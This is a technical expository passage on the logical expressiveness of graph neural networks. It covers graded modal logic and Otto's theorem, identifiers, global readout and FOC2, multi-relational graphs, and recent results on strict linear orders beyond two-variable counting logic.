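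The restriction to first-order formulas is essential. The property "some path leads from x to a green node" has the same truth value at nodes with the same unravellings, but no graded modal formula expresses it, since the path may be longer than the depth of any given formula. "x has an even number of neighbours" depends only on the unravelling of depth one, but expressing it would require counting without limit. Otto's proof shows that a first-order formula φ that respects unravellings needs only a bounded depth and bounded counts, where both bounds depend on q, the number of nested quantifiers in φ. The proof uses directed graphs, where a node's neighbours are the nodes its outgoing edges lead to.

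1. *Make the graph a tree near x.* Replace the surroundings of x by its unravelling to depth 2^q, and continue below that with copies of the original graph. The new graph is finite, and x has the same unravellings as before, so φ keeps its truth value.
2. *Bound the depth.* Let ℓ = 2^q − 1. Adding separate graphs with no connection to x does not change the unravellings of x, so it does not change φ either. Otto adds q copies of the whole graph and q copies of the part within ℓ steps of x. A marker game like the one for two-variable logic then shows that φ has the same truth value whether x lies in the whole graph or only in the part within ℓ steps. The second player can always answer a move with a spare copy, and there are enough copies for q moves.
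3. *Bound the counts.* On trees of depth ℓ, a formula with q nested quantifiers cannot count past some number c. The truth of φ therefore depends only on a capped tree, in which every count above c reads "c or more".
4. *Write the formula.* With finitely many colours, there are only finitely many capped trees of depth ℓ. A graded modal formula describes each of them, and φ is equivalent to the disjunction of the descriptions of those trees at whose root φ is true.

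A formula with three nested quantifiers, for instance, has an equivalent of depth at most 7. To get an idea of the descriptions in the last step, take depth one, c = 2 and the colours red and blue. The root has one of two colours, and the number of children of each colour is 0, 1 or "2 or more", which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 capped trees. The formula for a red root with exactly one red child and at least two blue ones is

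Red ∧ ◇≥1 Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue

### The exact limit

Barceló and colleagues combined Otto's theorem with the fact about unravellings and obtained the exact limit of local networks:

*Some local network captures a first-order formula φ(x) if and only if φ(x) is equivalent to a formula of graded modal logic.*

The recipe in the previous section gives a network for every graded modal formula. For the other direction, suppose that a local network with L layers captures φ. Take any two nodes, in finite graphs, whose unravellings are the same at every depth. Their unravellings are the same at depth L, so the network gives the same answer at both nodes, and φ therefore has the same truth value at both. This is the hypothesis of Otto's theorem, so φ is equivalent to a graded modal formula. Otto's setting is different, but Barceló and colleagues point out that the proof carries over to undirected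 graphs in which every node has exactly one colour.

This argument makes no assumption about the functions AGG and COM, so the limit comes from the architecture. A more complex aggregation function or a larger combination function cannot enable the network to compute any first-order formula beyond that limit.

The theorem also gives a practical way to show that no local network captures a formula, by finding two nodes with the same unravellings, only one of which satisfies the formula. For "x lies on a triangle", a node of the triangle and a node of the six-cycle are such a pair. If no such pair exists for a first-order formula, some local network captures it.

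*Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* extends the limit to monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of nodes. This logic can express, for example, that a path leads from x to a green node. If a local network computes a property expressible in this logic, then the property is also expressible in first-order logic, and therefore in graded modal logic.

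### Networks without a first-order formula

The theorem is much less informative for someone who has a trained network but no formula. Its proof starts from a first-order formula φ that the network is known to capture, and turns φ into a graded modal one. Even the bounds on depth and counts come from the quantifiers of φ, not from the network's weights. The proof therefore doesn't show how to find a formula for a given network. Cuenca Grau and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric because every graded modal formula has a network that computes it, but the converse requires assuming that the network computes a first-order property. They add that the conditions that ensure this "remain largely unexplored". A later section describes translations that do construct the formula for some restricted kinds of network.

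For other networks there is no formula to find. Grohe gives the example "x has twice as many neighbours of one colour as of another". If r is the number of red neighbours and b the number of blue ones, a single layer with a small feed-forward network can compute

ReLU( 1 − ReLU(r − 2b) − ReLU(2b − r) )

This is 1 if r = 2b. Otherwise r and 2b differ by at least 1, and the result is 0.

The theorem implies that no first-order formula expresses this property. If one did, a graded modal formula would express it too, because a local network computes it. Let N be the largest number in that graded modal formula. Take a node with 2N red and N blue neighbours, none of which has any other neighbour, and compare it with a node that has one more red neighbour. The formula cannot count past N, so it has the same truth value at both nodes, even though only the first has exactly twice as many red neighbours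 as blue ones.

A network can also compute a property outside first-order logic without carefully chosen weights. For example, a network that returns true when 1.3r − 0.7b is positive compares two counts that can both be arbitrarily large, so the same argument applies to it. It is enough for both counts to enter the same sum before either is capped. So there is no reason to assume that a trained network computes a first-order property just because its training labels came from one.

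If COM can be any function at all, the possibilities become extreme. A network can then check whether the number of neighbours is prime, or whether it belongs to some set of numbers for which no algorithm can decide membership, as *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* points out. The paper also gives an exact description that covers all of these cases. Networks with a fixed number of layers and real-valued vectors compute precisely the properties that a disjunction of graded modal formulas of bounded depth can express, where the disjunction may be infinite. With ◇=n for "exactly n neighbours", the disjunction for "twice as many red neighbours as blue" begins

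(◇=0 Red ∧ ◇=0 Blue) ∨ (◇=2 Red ∧ ◇=1 Blue) ∨ (◇=4 Red ∧ ◇=2 Blue) ∨ …

Such a disjunction always exists, because one can list the unravellings on which the network returns true and describe each with a formula. By the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, the disjunction is equivalent to a single finite formula exactly when the property is first-order. Soeteman and colleagues show that networks with sum aggregation and continuous combination functions can compute every property that depends only on the unravelling of some fixed depth, so arbitrary combination functions are not necessary.

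### Unique node identifiers

So far the only information at a node has been its colour, which many nodes share. In practice, nodes often have features that identify them uniquely, such as the coordinates of an atom or a random number added by the user. Soeteman and colleagues study what local networks can compute if every node also has a unique real number. They consider only networks whose answer does not depend on which distinct numbers the nodes receive, so each network still computes a property of the graph alone, but it can use the numbers to do so.

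Identifiers can help because they let a network check whether two paths end at the same node. For example, node a of a triangle a, b, c in which only b is red has the same unravellings as node 1 of a six-cycle in which only nodes 2 and 5 are red, so no ordinary local network gives the two nodes different answers. With identifiers, a network can compute at each of these nodes the sum y of the identifiers of the node's red neighbours and the sum z of the identifiers at the red ends of the node's two-step paths.

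| Node | Red neighbours | Red ends of two-step paths | \|y − z\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in the triangle | b | b | 0 |
| 1 in the six-cycle | 2 | 5 | greater than 0 |

The identifiers affect the value of |y − z| but not whether it is positive. Soeteman and colleagues add a graded modal check to handle all other graphs. The resulting network returns true when its output is positive, which happens at every node except those in the position of a in a copy of this triangle.

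The gain is fragile, however, because the identifiers of nodes 2 and 5 can be arbitrarily close together, which brings the output on the six-cycle arbitrarily close to 0, the output on the triangle. If a network with continuous combination functions returns true at a node of the triangle, its output there is positive. When opposite nodes of the six-cycle have nearly equal identifiers that match those of the triangle, the output on the six-cycle is close to that value by continuity, and hence also positive. Since the answer must not depend on the identifiers, the network returns true on the six-cycle for all of them. A continuous network can therefore compute "not in this position in this triangle" but not its negation, and it still cannot compute "x lies on a triangle".

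If a continuous network must output a positive number for true and a negative number for false, never 0, the argument works in both directions. Soeteman and colleagues prove that an ordinary local network can then compute any property that such a network computes with identifiers. For first-order properties, the limit is therefore graded modal logic again.

With discontinuous combination functions, however, local networks with sum aggregation and identifiers can compute every property that depends only on the part of the graph within some fixed distance of x, including "x lies on a triangle". Before each sum, the network applies a function f to each vector, and f is chosen so that the sum determines the multiset of vectors. Every node can thus collect a complete description of its surroundings, and the identifiers show which parts refer to the same node.

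Identifiers used in practice have limited precision, so two different ones cannot be arbitrarily close. If identifiers are at least some fixed distance ε apart, the same result needs only continuous functions, and the outputs can be at least 1 for true and at most 0 for false. For networks that sum over neighbours and use only ReLU, identifiers help if they all come from a bounded interval. It is not known whether they help if they can be any real numbers.

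Identifiers also let networks that take the maximum over neighbours, instead of the sum, compute more properties. Without identifiers, these networks cannot distinguish one neighbour from two neighbours of the same colour. With identifiers, they can subtract the smallest identifier among a node's neighbours from the largest, and the difference is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbours. But every property they compute can still be expressed in order-invariant first-order logic, whose formulas may refer to an ordering of the nodes as long as their truth does not depend on which ordering is chosen. This logic cannot express "x has an even number of neighbours", so these networks cannot compute that property.

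No algorithm can decide in general whether the answers of a network trained on graphs with identifiers are independent of those identifiers. Soeteman and colleagues prove this for networks that aggregate by maximum and use piecewise linear, possibly discontinuous combination functions. They note that the same argument covers networks that aggregate by sum and use ReLU.

None of this lets the network compute "x is red and some node is green". In the graph with two nodes, u and v, and no edge, v has its own identifier but receives nothing from u, so v's vector is the same whether u is red or green.

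## Global readout and the whole of two-variable counting logic

A *readout network* (called an aggregate-combine-readout graph neural network, or ACR-GNN, in the papers) gives every node a summary of the whole graph in every layer, so it can compute "x is red and some node is green". Barceló and colleagues proved that readout networks can compute every FOC2 classifier. Their proof extends the method for turning graded modal formulas into weights.

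### Layers with a global sum

A layer of a readout network has a third function, READ, which merges the vectors of all nodes in the graph into one:

h′(v) = COM( h(v), AGG{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v }, READ{ h(u) : u is any node } )

In the simple version, READ is a sum, like AGG, and a third matrix R determines how the total enters the new vector:

h′(v) = σ( h(v)C + s(v)A + gR + b )

Here g is the sum over all nodes, including v, and is the same for every node, so a program computes it once per layer. For "x is red and some node is green", one layer computes σ(g) for the coordinate "green", which is 1 if the graph has a green node and 0 otherwise. The next layer combines this value with the node's own colour.

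In much of the machine-learning literature, "readout" means a function that turns the final vectors of all nodes into a single answer about the graph. Here the readout happens between layers, and the network still gives one answer per node. Grohe notes that a *virtual node*, an extra node joined to all the others, has essentially the same effect, because it collects the sum in one layer and passes it back in the next.

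With a readout, a network can also separate nodes that look alike locally but lie in graphs of different sizes. For example, if g is the readout's count of grey nodes, σ(g − 5) is 0 in a cycle of five grey nodes and 1 in a cycle of six. The readout does not help distinguish a pair of triangles from a six-cycle. Both graphs have six grey nodes with two neighbours each, so all twelve nodes receive the same inputs in every layer. The network therefore cannot compute "x lies on a triangle", and no FOC2 formula expresses it either.

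### Rewriting formulas so that they fit into node vectors

In graded modal logic, every subformula is true or false at a single node, so it fits into one coordinate of that node's vector. FOC2 also has subformulas about two nodes at once, as in

∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∨ (Red(x) ∧ Blue(y)) )

The part in the outer brackets depends on both x and y, so no coordinate of a single node's vector can hold its truth value. The proof therefore first translates FOC2 into a modal language called *EMLC*, in which every subformula concerns one node.

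Like graded modal logic, EMLC has colours, "not" and "and", but its quantifier is more general. The formula ⟨S⟩≥N φ holds at a node x if at least N nodes in the set S satisfy φ. S can be any set formed by union, intersection and complement from id, which contains only x, and e, which contains the neighbours of x. So ⟨e⟩≥N is the ◇≥N of graded modal logic, and ⟨¬e⟩≥2 ⟨e⟩≥3 Green means "at least two nodes that are not neighbours of x have at least three green neighbours each".

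Every EMLC formula is easy to write in FOC2. For example, ⟨¬e⟩≥N φ becomes ∃≥N y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ φ(y) ). The converse is harder. Lutz, Sattler and Wolter (2001), in *Modal Logics and the two-variable fragment*, proved it for two-variable logic without counting. (Their language can also reverse the direction of a relation, which is unnecessary for undirected edges.) Barceló and colleagues state that the proof extends to counting quantifiers but do not write it out. Chen and Wang (2023), in *Calibrate and Boost Logical Expressiveness of GNN Over Multi-Relational and Temporal Graphs*, prove a version with counting in full. With one kind of edge, their argument translates a formula ∃≥N y φ(x, y) as follows, starting with the innermost quantifiers:

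1. *Sort the parts of φ.* Each part is a statement about x alone, a statement about y alone, or one of E(x, y) and x = y. There are no other parts, because a quantifier inside φ uses up one of the two variable names and leaves at most one free.
2. *Move the statements about x out of the quantifier.* Their truth does not depend on y, so one can treat each combination of truth values as a separate case.
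3. *Distinguish three positions of y.* Either y is x, or y is a neighbour of x, or y is some other node. In each position, the truth values of E(x, y) and x = y are known, which leaves a condition on y alone.
4. *Split the number N.* At least N nodes satisfy φ if N is a sum of three numbers such that each position contributes at least its share. There are only finitely many ways to split N, so a disjunction can list them all.

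In the example, the only statement about x is Red(x). If x is not red, y has to be a neighbour. If x is red, y can be any neighbour or any other blue node, and x itself does not count because it is not blue. The two nodes can then be two neighbours, one of each kind, or two blue nodes that are not neighbours. With ⊤ for a formula that is always true, the translation is

(¬Red ∧ ⟨e⟩≥2 ⊤) ∨ (Red ∧ ( ⟨e⟩≥2 ⊤ ∨ (⟨e⟩≥1 ⊤ ∧ ⟨¬e ∩ ¬id⟩≥1 Blue) ∨ ⟨¬e ∩ ¬id⟩≥2 Blue ))

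The translation can make a formula much longer. Ten different statements about x inside one quantifier can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Lutz and colleagues describe their modal language as equally expressive but less succinct. The network needs a coordinate for every subformula of the translation, so it can be far larger than one would expect from the original FOC2 formula.

### Eight sets of nodes

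There are infinitely many expressions for S, but they describe only eight different sets. A node v divides the graph into three blocks: v itself, its neighbours, and all remaining nodes. The sets id and e each contain all or none of each block, and union, intersection and complement preserve this property. Each S is therefore a union of zero or more of the three blocks, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities.

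For each of these sets, a network can count the members that satisfy a subformula φk. It needs only hk, the node's own value in coordinate k, together with the sum sk over its neighbours and the sum gk over all nodes:

| Nodes in S | Expression | Number that satisfy φk |
|---|---|---|
| v itself | id | hk |
| the neighbours of v | e | sk |
| v and its neighbours | id ∪ e | hk + sk |
| all nodes | e ∪ ¬e | gk |
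| all nodes except v | ¬id | gk − hk |
| all non-neighbours, including v | ¬e | gk − sk |
| all non-neighbours except v | ¬e ∩ ¬id | gk − hk − sk |
| none | e ∩ ¬e | 0 |

The weights for φℓ = ⟨S⟩≥N φk follow directly from the last column. The entries of C, A and R in row k and column ℓ are the factors of hk, sk and gk, and bℓ is −N + 1. For "at least N non-neighbours", R(k, ℓ) = 1 and A(k, ℓ) = −1, and the layer computes

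σ( gk − sk − N + 1 )

This is the total minus the neighbours, compared with N. The columns for colours, "and" and "not" do not change, and their entries in R are all zero.

The proof that the final answer is right is the same induction as before, since gk is exactly the number of nodes that satisfy φk once coordinate k is correct at every node. Since every FOC2 classifier has an EMLC translation, this proves the theorem:

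*For every FOC2 classifier, some readout network captures it.*

The network uses sums for both AGG and READ and has the same weights in every layer. The next section discusses whether readout networks capture any first-order formulas outside FOC2.

### A worked example with non-neighbours

In EMLC, the formula "x is red, and some node not joined to x has at least two blue neighbours" is Red ∧ ⟨¬e⟩≥1 ⟨e⟩≥2 Blue, with these subformulas:

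- φ1 = Red
- φ2 = Blue
- φ3 = ⟨e⟩≥2 Blue, which the network computes as σ(s2 − 1)
- φ4 = ⟨¬e⟩≥1 φ3, which it computes as σ(g3 − s3)
- φ5 = φ1 ∧ φ4, which it computes as σ(h1 + h4 − 1)

Take the four-node graph from the earlier sections and add a red node f, joined only to a. Nodes a, d and f are red, and b and c are blue:

```
   f --- a --- b
          \   /
            c --- d
```

Only a has at least two blue neighbours, so g3 = 1 once coordinate 3 is correct. The coordinates settle at the following values:

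| Node | Neighbours | h3 | s3 | h4 = σ(1 − s3) | h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | a, b, d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f | a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Node a is the only node with two blue neighbours. The formula therefore holds at d, which is not joined to a, and fails at f, which is. It also holds at a, because a is not joined to itself and so counts as one of its own non-neighbours. Using the set ¬e ∩ ¬id instead would require the non-neighbour to be a different node. The column for that set also subtracts h3, so h4 at a becomes σ(1 − 1 − 0) = 0 and the formula fails there.

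If we add a separate path of three blue nodes to the graph, the path's middle node also has two blue neighbours, so the total g3 rises to 2 and h4 at f becomes σ(2 − 1) = 1. The answer at f changes from false to true even though nothing connects f to the new nodes.

The subtraction makes the exact size of the weights important. Suppose A(3, 4) were −0.999 instead of −1. On a graph with 1,000 nodes that satisfy φ3, a red node joined to all of them would get σ(1,000 − 999) = 1 in coordinate 4, and the network would wrongly return true. In the recipe for graded modal logic, an entry of 0.999 in place of 1 could also cause errors, but only when a count is close to N. Here the network compares two numbers that can both be arbitrarily large, so even a small relative error in either weight can change the result by more than a difference of one node would, once the numbers are large enough.

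### A single readout is enough

The recipe uses a readout in every layer, and the number of layers grows with the formula. Since a global computation can be expensive, Barceló and colleagues asked how many readouts are necessary, and proved that one is always enough:

*For every FOC2 classifier, some network captures it that consists of local layers followed by one final layer with a readout.*

In the proof, the local layers only compute, at each node, a number that encodes the node's unravelling. The readout then gathers the numbers of all nodes, and the last combination function computes the truth value of the whole formula, which is not evaluated layer by layer.

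The encoding relies on the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. At the start, each node has a number for its colour, say 0 for red and 1 for blue. In each layer, a node with the number n gets a new number. This is 2ⁿ times one odd prime for each neighbour, where a neighbour with the number m contributes the prime in position m + 2 of the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. A red neighbour thus contributes 3, and a blue neighbour 5. In the five-node graph above, the first layer gives these results:

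| Node | Start | Neighbours' colours | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | blue, blue, red | 2⁰ × 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 |
| b | 1 | red, blue | 2¹ × 3 × 5 = 30 |
| c | 1 | red, blue, red | 2¹ × 3 × 5 × 3 = 90 |
| d | 0 | blue | 2⁰ × 5 = 5 |
| f | 0 | red | 2⁰ × 3 = 3 |

Factorising 90 into 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 shows that c is blue and has two red neighbours and one blue one. After L layers, the whole unravelling of depth L can be recovered in the same way. This encoding works on all graphs because, unlike Xu and colleagues' encoding by sums, it needs no limit on the number of neighbours.

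For a formula with L nested quantifiers, L local layers are enough. The readout encodes the multiset of all nodes' numbers as one more product of primes. The last combination function decodes this product and the node's own number to recover the node's unravelling and a list of the unravellings of all nodes in the graph. It then labels the nodes of these trees with the subformulas they satisfy, starting with the innermost. To decide ⟨¬e⟩≥N φ at a tree node, it counts the trees in the list whose root satisfies φ, subtracts the number of the tree node's children that satisfy φ, and compares the result with N. This works because the paths in an unravelling may turn back, so the children of a tree node represent all neighbours of the corresponding graph node.

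For the example formula, the list contains one tree whose root has at least two blue children, the tree of a. The root of f's own unravelling has only one child, a copy of a, which also has two blue children. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the formula is false at f, as before.

Nobody would build such a network. In this small graph, the number at node c is 90 after the first layer and

2⁹⁰ × 389 × 131 × 17

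after the second, which has 34 digits. A third layer would use this number as an exponent, and the result would have more than 10³² digits. The last combination function would also have to factorise such numbers, reconstruct trees and evaluate a logical formula on them, which is nothing like the small feed-forward network that a practical design uses. Barceló and colleagues themselves describe the construction as "mostly for theoretical purposes". It shows that a single readout can carry enough information for any FOC2 formula. It does not give a usable network with one readout, and the simpler recipe with many readouts remains the better guide to what weights could look like.

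### Graphs with several kinds of edges

So far we have assumed that the graph has only one kind of edge, without a direction. Knowledge graphs usually have many kinds, such as "father" and "spouse" in a family tree. FOC2 extends to them by replacing E with a separate symbol for each relation. Networks usually handle them by aggregating over the neighbours in each relation separately. Chen and Wang show that adding a global readout to such networks is no longer enough to capture all of FOC2.

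Suppose that the nodes are people and that two people can be colleagues, friends or both. Consider the formula "x has a colleague who is also a friend":

∃y ( Colleague(x, y) ∧ Friend(x, y) )

Two graphs with four people each show that no readout network of this type captures it. In the first graph, a and b are both colleagues and friends, and so are c and d. In the second, a and b are colleagues, as are c and d, while a and c are friends, as are b and d:

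```
   first graph            second graph

   a ===== b              a ----- b
                          :       :
   c ===== d              c ----- d

   ----- colleagues    : friends    ===== both
```

The formula is true at everyone in the first graph and at nobody in the second. But everyone in both graphs has exactly one colleague and exactly one friend. If all eight people have the same vector before a layer, each receives that vector once from a colleague and once from a friend, and the readout merges four copies of it in each graph. So all eight still have the same vector after the layer. This holds for any choice of functions and any number of layers.

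The recipe fails here because the relations overlap. A node receives one sum over its colleagues and another over its friends, and neither sum shows how many people are in both groups. The same problem affects non-neighbours, because subtracting colleagues and friends from the total subtracts twice anyone who is both a colleague and a friend. The network cannot correct this without information about the overlap.

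If no two nodes have more than one relation between them, there is no overlap, and Chen and Wang prove that readout networks again capture every FOC2 classifier. They treat a directed relation and its reverse as two relations, so even a single directed relation, such as "follows" on a social network, can violate this condition. Another counterexample compares two pairs of people who follow each other with a ring of four people who each follow the next. In both graphs, everyone follows one person and has one follower, but these are the same person only in the pairs.

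Grohe, on the other hand, remarks that the results for undirected graphs extend to directed graphs with several kinds of edges. The two positions are compatible if a network can use all the relations between two nodes together. One way is to replace the original relations with "colleague only", "friend only" and "both", so that every pair of nodes has at most one relation. But m original relations can produce up to 2ᵐ − 1 new ones, each with its own weights.

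Chen and Wang propose a different repair, which changes the graph before the network runs. For any two nodes a and b with at least one relation between them, they add two new nodes, ab and ba. One new kind of edge joins ab to a and ba to b, and another joins ab to ba. Copies of all the original relations between a and b now run between ab and ba, and an extra label marks the original nodes:

```
   before:   a ===== b

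   after:    a ----- ab ===== ba ----- b
```

The new node ab stands for the pair of a and b as seen from a. Its only neighbours are a and ba, and the original relations lead only to ba. So if ab has a neighbour by "colleague" and a neighbour by "friend", both are ba. "Colleague and friend" thus becomes a property of the node ab, and that node's vector can hold it. The example formula becomes "x is joined to a new node that has both a colleague and a friend", which is true at a in the first graph and false in the second.

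The network also uses subtraction to count the nodes that satisfy φ and have no relation to a. It takes the number of original nodes that satisfy φ and subtracts the number of new nodes next to a that lead to a node satisfying φ. This subtracts each related node satisfying φ exactly once, however many relations it has to a. With these changes, readout networks capture every FOC2 classifier on graphs with any fixed set of relations. The transformation takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but information from b now needs three steps to reach a instead of one, so the network needs more layers.

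Overlapping relations are common in graphs that change over time, because one can treat "colleagues in 2024" and "colleagues in 2025" as two relations. Chen and Wang trained networks on 7,000 synthetic graphs of this kind, labelled by the formula "at least two nodes are joined to x at both time 1 and time 2". Without the transformation, readout networks with sum aggregation classified 95.5% of the nodes in the test graphs correctly, even though no setting of their weights captures the formula. The transformation raised accuracy to 100% on this formula and from 81.0% to 95.5% on a more complex one.

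On real data the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.2% on AIFB and from 85.3% to 88.2% on MUTAG, both of which have several relations. On Brain-10, whose graphs change over time, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.0%. Chen and Wang suggest that some common benchmarks may be inadequate for testing more expressive networks.

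## What global readout computes beyond two-variable counting logic

Readout networks capture every FOC2 classifier, but Barceló and colleagues left open whether they capture any other first-order classifiers. Local networks capture no first-order classifier outside graded modal logic, so a negative answer would have matched that result. Grohe listed the question among open theoretical problems, and several research groups tried to solve it. It stayed open for about five years, until Hauke and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* that readout networks do capture more than FOC2. Their example is the property that the edges form a strict linear order.

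### Strict linear orders

This property concerns directed graphs, so E(x, y) now means that an edge leads from x to y. We call y a successor of x, and x a predecessor of y. The edges form a strict linear order if they rank all the nodes without ties, with an edge from each node to every node that comes after it. In first-order logic, where → stands for "if … then", this takes three conditions:

- No node has an edge to itself: ∀x ¬E(x, x)
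- An edge joins any two different nodes: ∀x ∀y ( x = y ∨ E(x, y) ∨ E(y, x) )
- The edges are transitive: ∀x ∀y ∀z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) → E(x, z) )

As a node classifier, the property is true at every node of a strict linear order and at no node of any other graph. Only transitivity uses a third variable. A readout network cannot check transitivity directly, because it cannot tell whether a node two steps away is also one step away. Hauke and Wałęga therefore replace transitivity with a condition on numbers:

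*A finite directed graph is a strict linear order if and only if no node has an edge to itself, an edge joins any two different nodes, and no two nodes have the same number of successors.*

In a strict linear order on n nodes, the numbers of successors are n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, so they all differ. For the converse, suppose a graph on n nodes meets the three conditions. Each node has between 0 and n − 1 successors, so each of these n numbers occurs exactly once. Let vᵢ be the node with i successors. Since v₀ has none, every other node must have an edge to v₀. Then v₀ is the only successor of v₁, so all the remaining nodes must have an edge to v₁ as well. The two successors of v₂ are therefore v₀ and v₁, and the argument continues in the same way. Every node thus has edges to exactly the nodes with smaller indices, so the graph is a strict linear order.

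### A network with three layers

The network that Hauke and Wałęga construct counts predecessors instead of successors. This makes no difference, because reversing all the edges of a strict linear order gives another strict linear order. In the first layer, a node with k predecessors gets the number 10ᵏ. In the second, it keeps this number and adds up the numbers of its predecessors. On the order 1, 2, 3, 4 the results are:

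| Node | Predecessors | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | (10, 1) |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 100 | (100, 11) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1,000 | (1,000, 111) |

The third layer uses the readout, which receives the pairs of all nodes. It returns 1 if all the first entries differ and, in every pair, the second entry has as many ones as the first has zeros. Otherwise it returns 0.

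The check on the second entries ensures that an edge joins every two nodes. For example, a graph with the edges a → c, b → c and c → b has no edge between a and b. Its nodes a, b and c have 0, 1 and 2 predecessors, so the first entries all differ. But b's only predecessor is c, whose first entry is 100, so b gets the pair (10, 100) instead of (10, 1), and the readout returns 0.

This network uses functions designed for the purpose. Its first aggregation function raises 10 to the power of the number of predecessors, and its readout compares every pair of nodes. The theorem therefore left open whether graph neural networks built from the usual sums and feed-forward networks can also compute properties that FOC2 cannot express.

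### The WL test with bounded counting

It remains to show that no FOC2 formula defines strict linear orders. Immerman and Kozen showed in 1989 that two-variable logic without counting cannot define them, and Hauke and Wałęga note that the result with counting follows from work published in 2016. They give a direct proof, which they can adapt to undirected graphs.

The proof uses a version of the WL test that cannot count beyond a fixed number c. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour and the colours of all other nodes in four groups: nodes joined to it in both directions, by an incoming edge only, by an outgoing edge only, and not at all. Within each group, the test treats any number of nodes above c as c. If c is 2, for instance, five red predecessors have the same effect as two. This test matches a part of FOC2 exactly:

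*Two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds if and only if they satisfy the same FOC2 formulas with at most ℓ nested quantifiers and no counting number above c.*

Every FOC2 formula has some depth ℓ and some largest number c. To rule out all of them, it is enough to find, for each ℓ and c, a strict linear order and another graph that the test cannot tell apart. For ℓ = 2 and c = 2, take an order on eleven nodes, numbered from −5 to 5. All nodes start with the same colour m, and the test recolours them as follows:

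```
node        -5  -4  -3  -2  -1   0   1   2   3   4   5
start        m   m   m   m   m   m   m   m   m   m   m
round 1      a   b   m   m   m   m   m   m   m   y   z
round 2      a   b   c   d   m   m   m   w   x   y   z
```

In round 1, node −5 has no predecessors, node −4 has one, and all later nodes have "two or more". The same happens with successors at the other end. Each round separates two more nodes at each end, so nodes −1, 0 and 1 still share a colour after round 2.

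Reversing the edge from −1 to 1 creates the cycle −1 → 0 → 1 → −1, so the graph is no longer a strict linear order, but the colours stay the same. At the start of round 2, node −1 has two predecessors of colour m in the original order (−3 and −2) and three in the changed graph (−3, −2 and 1). The number of its successors of colour m falls from four to three. The test records each of these counts as "two or more". The same reasoning applies to node 1, and the edges of all other nodes are unchanged.

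For general ℓ and c, the same construction works with 2(ℓc + 1) + 1 nodes. Hauke and Wałęga prove by induction that each round separates at most c more nodes at each end, so the three middle nodes still share a colour after ℓ rounds. Every FOC2 formula therefore has the same truth value on some strict linear order and on some graph that is not a strict linear order.

Without the limit on counting, a single round would be enough to distinguish the two graphs. In the order on eleven nodes, every node has a different number of successors, but after the reversal, nodes −1, 0 and 1 all have five. An FOC2 formula can express this particular difference as "at least two nodes have exactly five successors". Larger orders need larger numbers, so covering all of them would take infinitely many formulas, one for each i, saying that at most one node has exactly i successors. First-order logic doesn't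 need these formulas because it can use a third variable to express transitivity without counting.

Hauke and Wałęga conclude from this that FOC2 can express more first-order properties if its formulas may be infinitely long. But Otto's theorem implies that allowing infinitely long formulas adds no first-order properties to those graded modal logic can already express. The argument that gave the exact limit of local networks therefore has no counterpart for readout networks and FOC2.

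### From directed to undirected graphs

On directed graphs, neither FOC2 nor readout networks are more expressive than the other. The networks capture strict linear orders, but as Chen and Wang's counterexample shows, they cannot compute "x has an edge to some node that also has an edge to x", which is an FOC2 formula. Barceló and colleagues had asked about undirected graphs, where the networks do capture all of FOC2. To answer their question, Hauke and Wałęga encode each directed edge as a path of three undirected edges with two new nodes:

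```
   directed:      u ----------------> w

   undirected:    u ----- p ----- q ----- w
```

The original nodes share one colour, and the new nodes p and q each have their own, so the order of the colours along the path shows the direction of the edge. A strict linear order on four nodes has six edges and becomes an undirected graph with 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 nodes. A first-order formula can express the new property, "the graph encodes a strict linear order", by requiring that the colours and paths have the right form, that exactly one such path joins any two original nodes, and that no three original nodes form a directed cycle.

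A five-layer network captures it. The first layer gives each original node the number 10ʲ, where j is its number of successors, which equals its number of neighbours of colour p. The next three layers carry these numbers backwards along the paths, and each original node merges its successors' numbers into a single number such as 111. The fifth layer uses a readout to check whether, for all i < j below the number of original nodes, some node with j successors has an edge to a node with i successors.

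Reversing the middle edge before encoding the order again produces two graphs that the bounded test cannot distinguish, so no FOC2 formula defines the property. On undirected graphs, readout networks can therefore compute every FOC2 classifier and some first-order classifiers that FOC2 cannot define.

### Sums are enough

Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, proved that this does not depend on specially designed functions. Networks that use only sums for AGG and READ, and a linear step followed by ReLU for COM, also capture first-order properties outside FOC2. The proof characterises strict linear orders with just two totals:

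*A directed graph on n nodes is a strict linear order if and only if it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step walks.*

A two-step walk goes from u to v and on to w along the direction of the edges, and may return to a node it has already visited. The theorem also covers graphs with loops. A strict linear order on three nodes must have three edges and one two-step walk. Here are three graphs with three edges each:

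| Edges | Two-step walks | Number of walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 1 |
| 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 → 3, 2 → 3 → 1, 3 → 1 → 2 | 3 |
| 1 → 2, 2 → 1, 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 → 1, 1 → 2 → 3, 2 → 1 → 2 | 3 |

Only the graph in the top row is a strict linear order.

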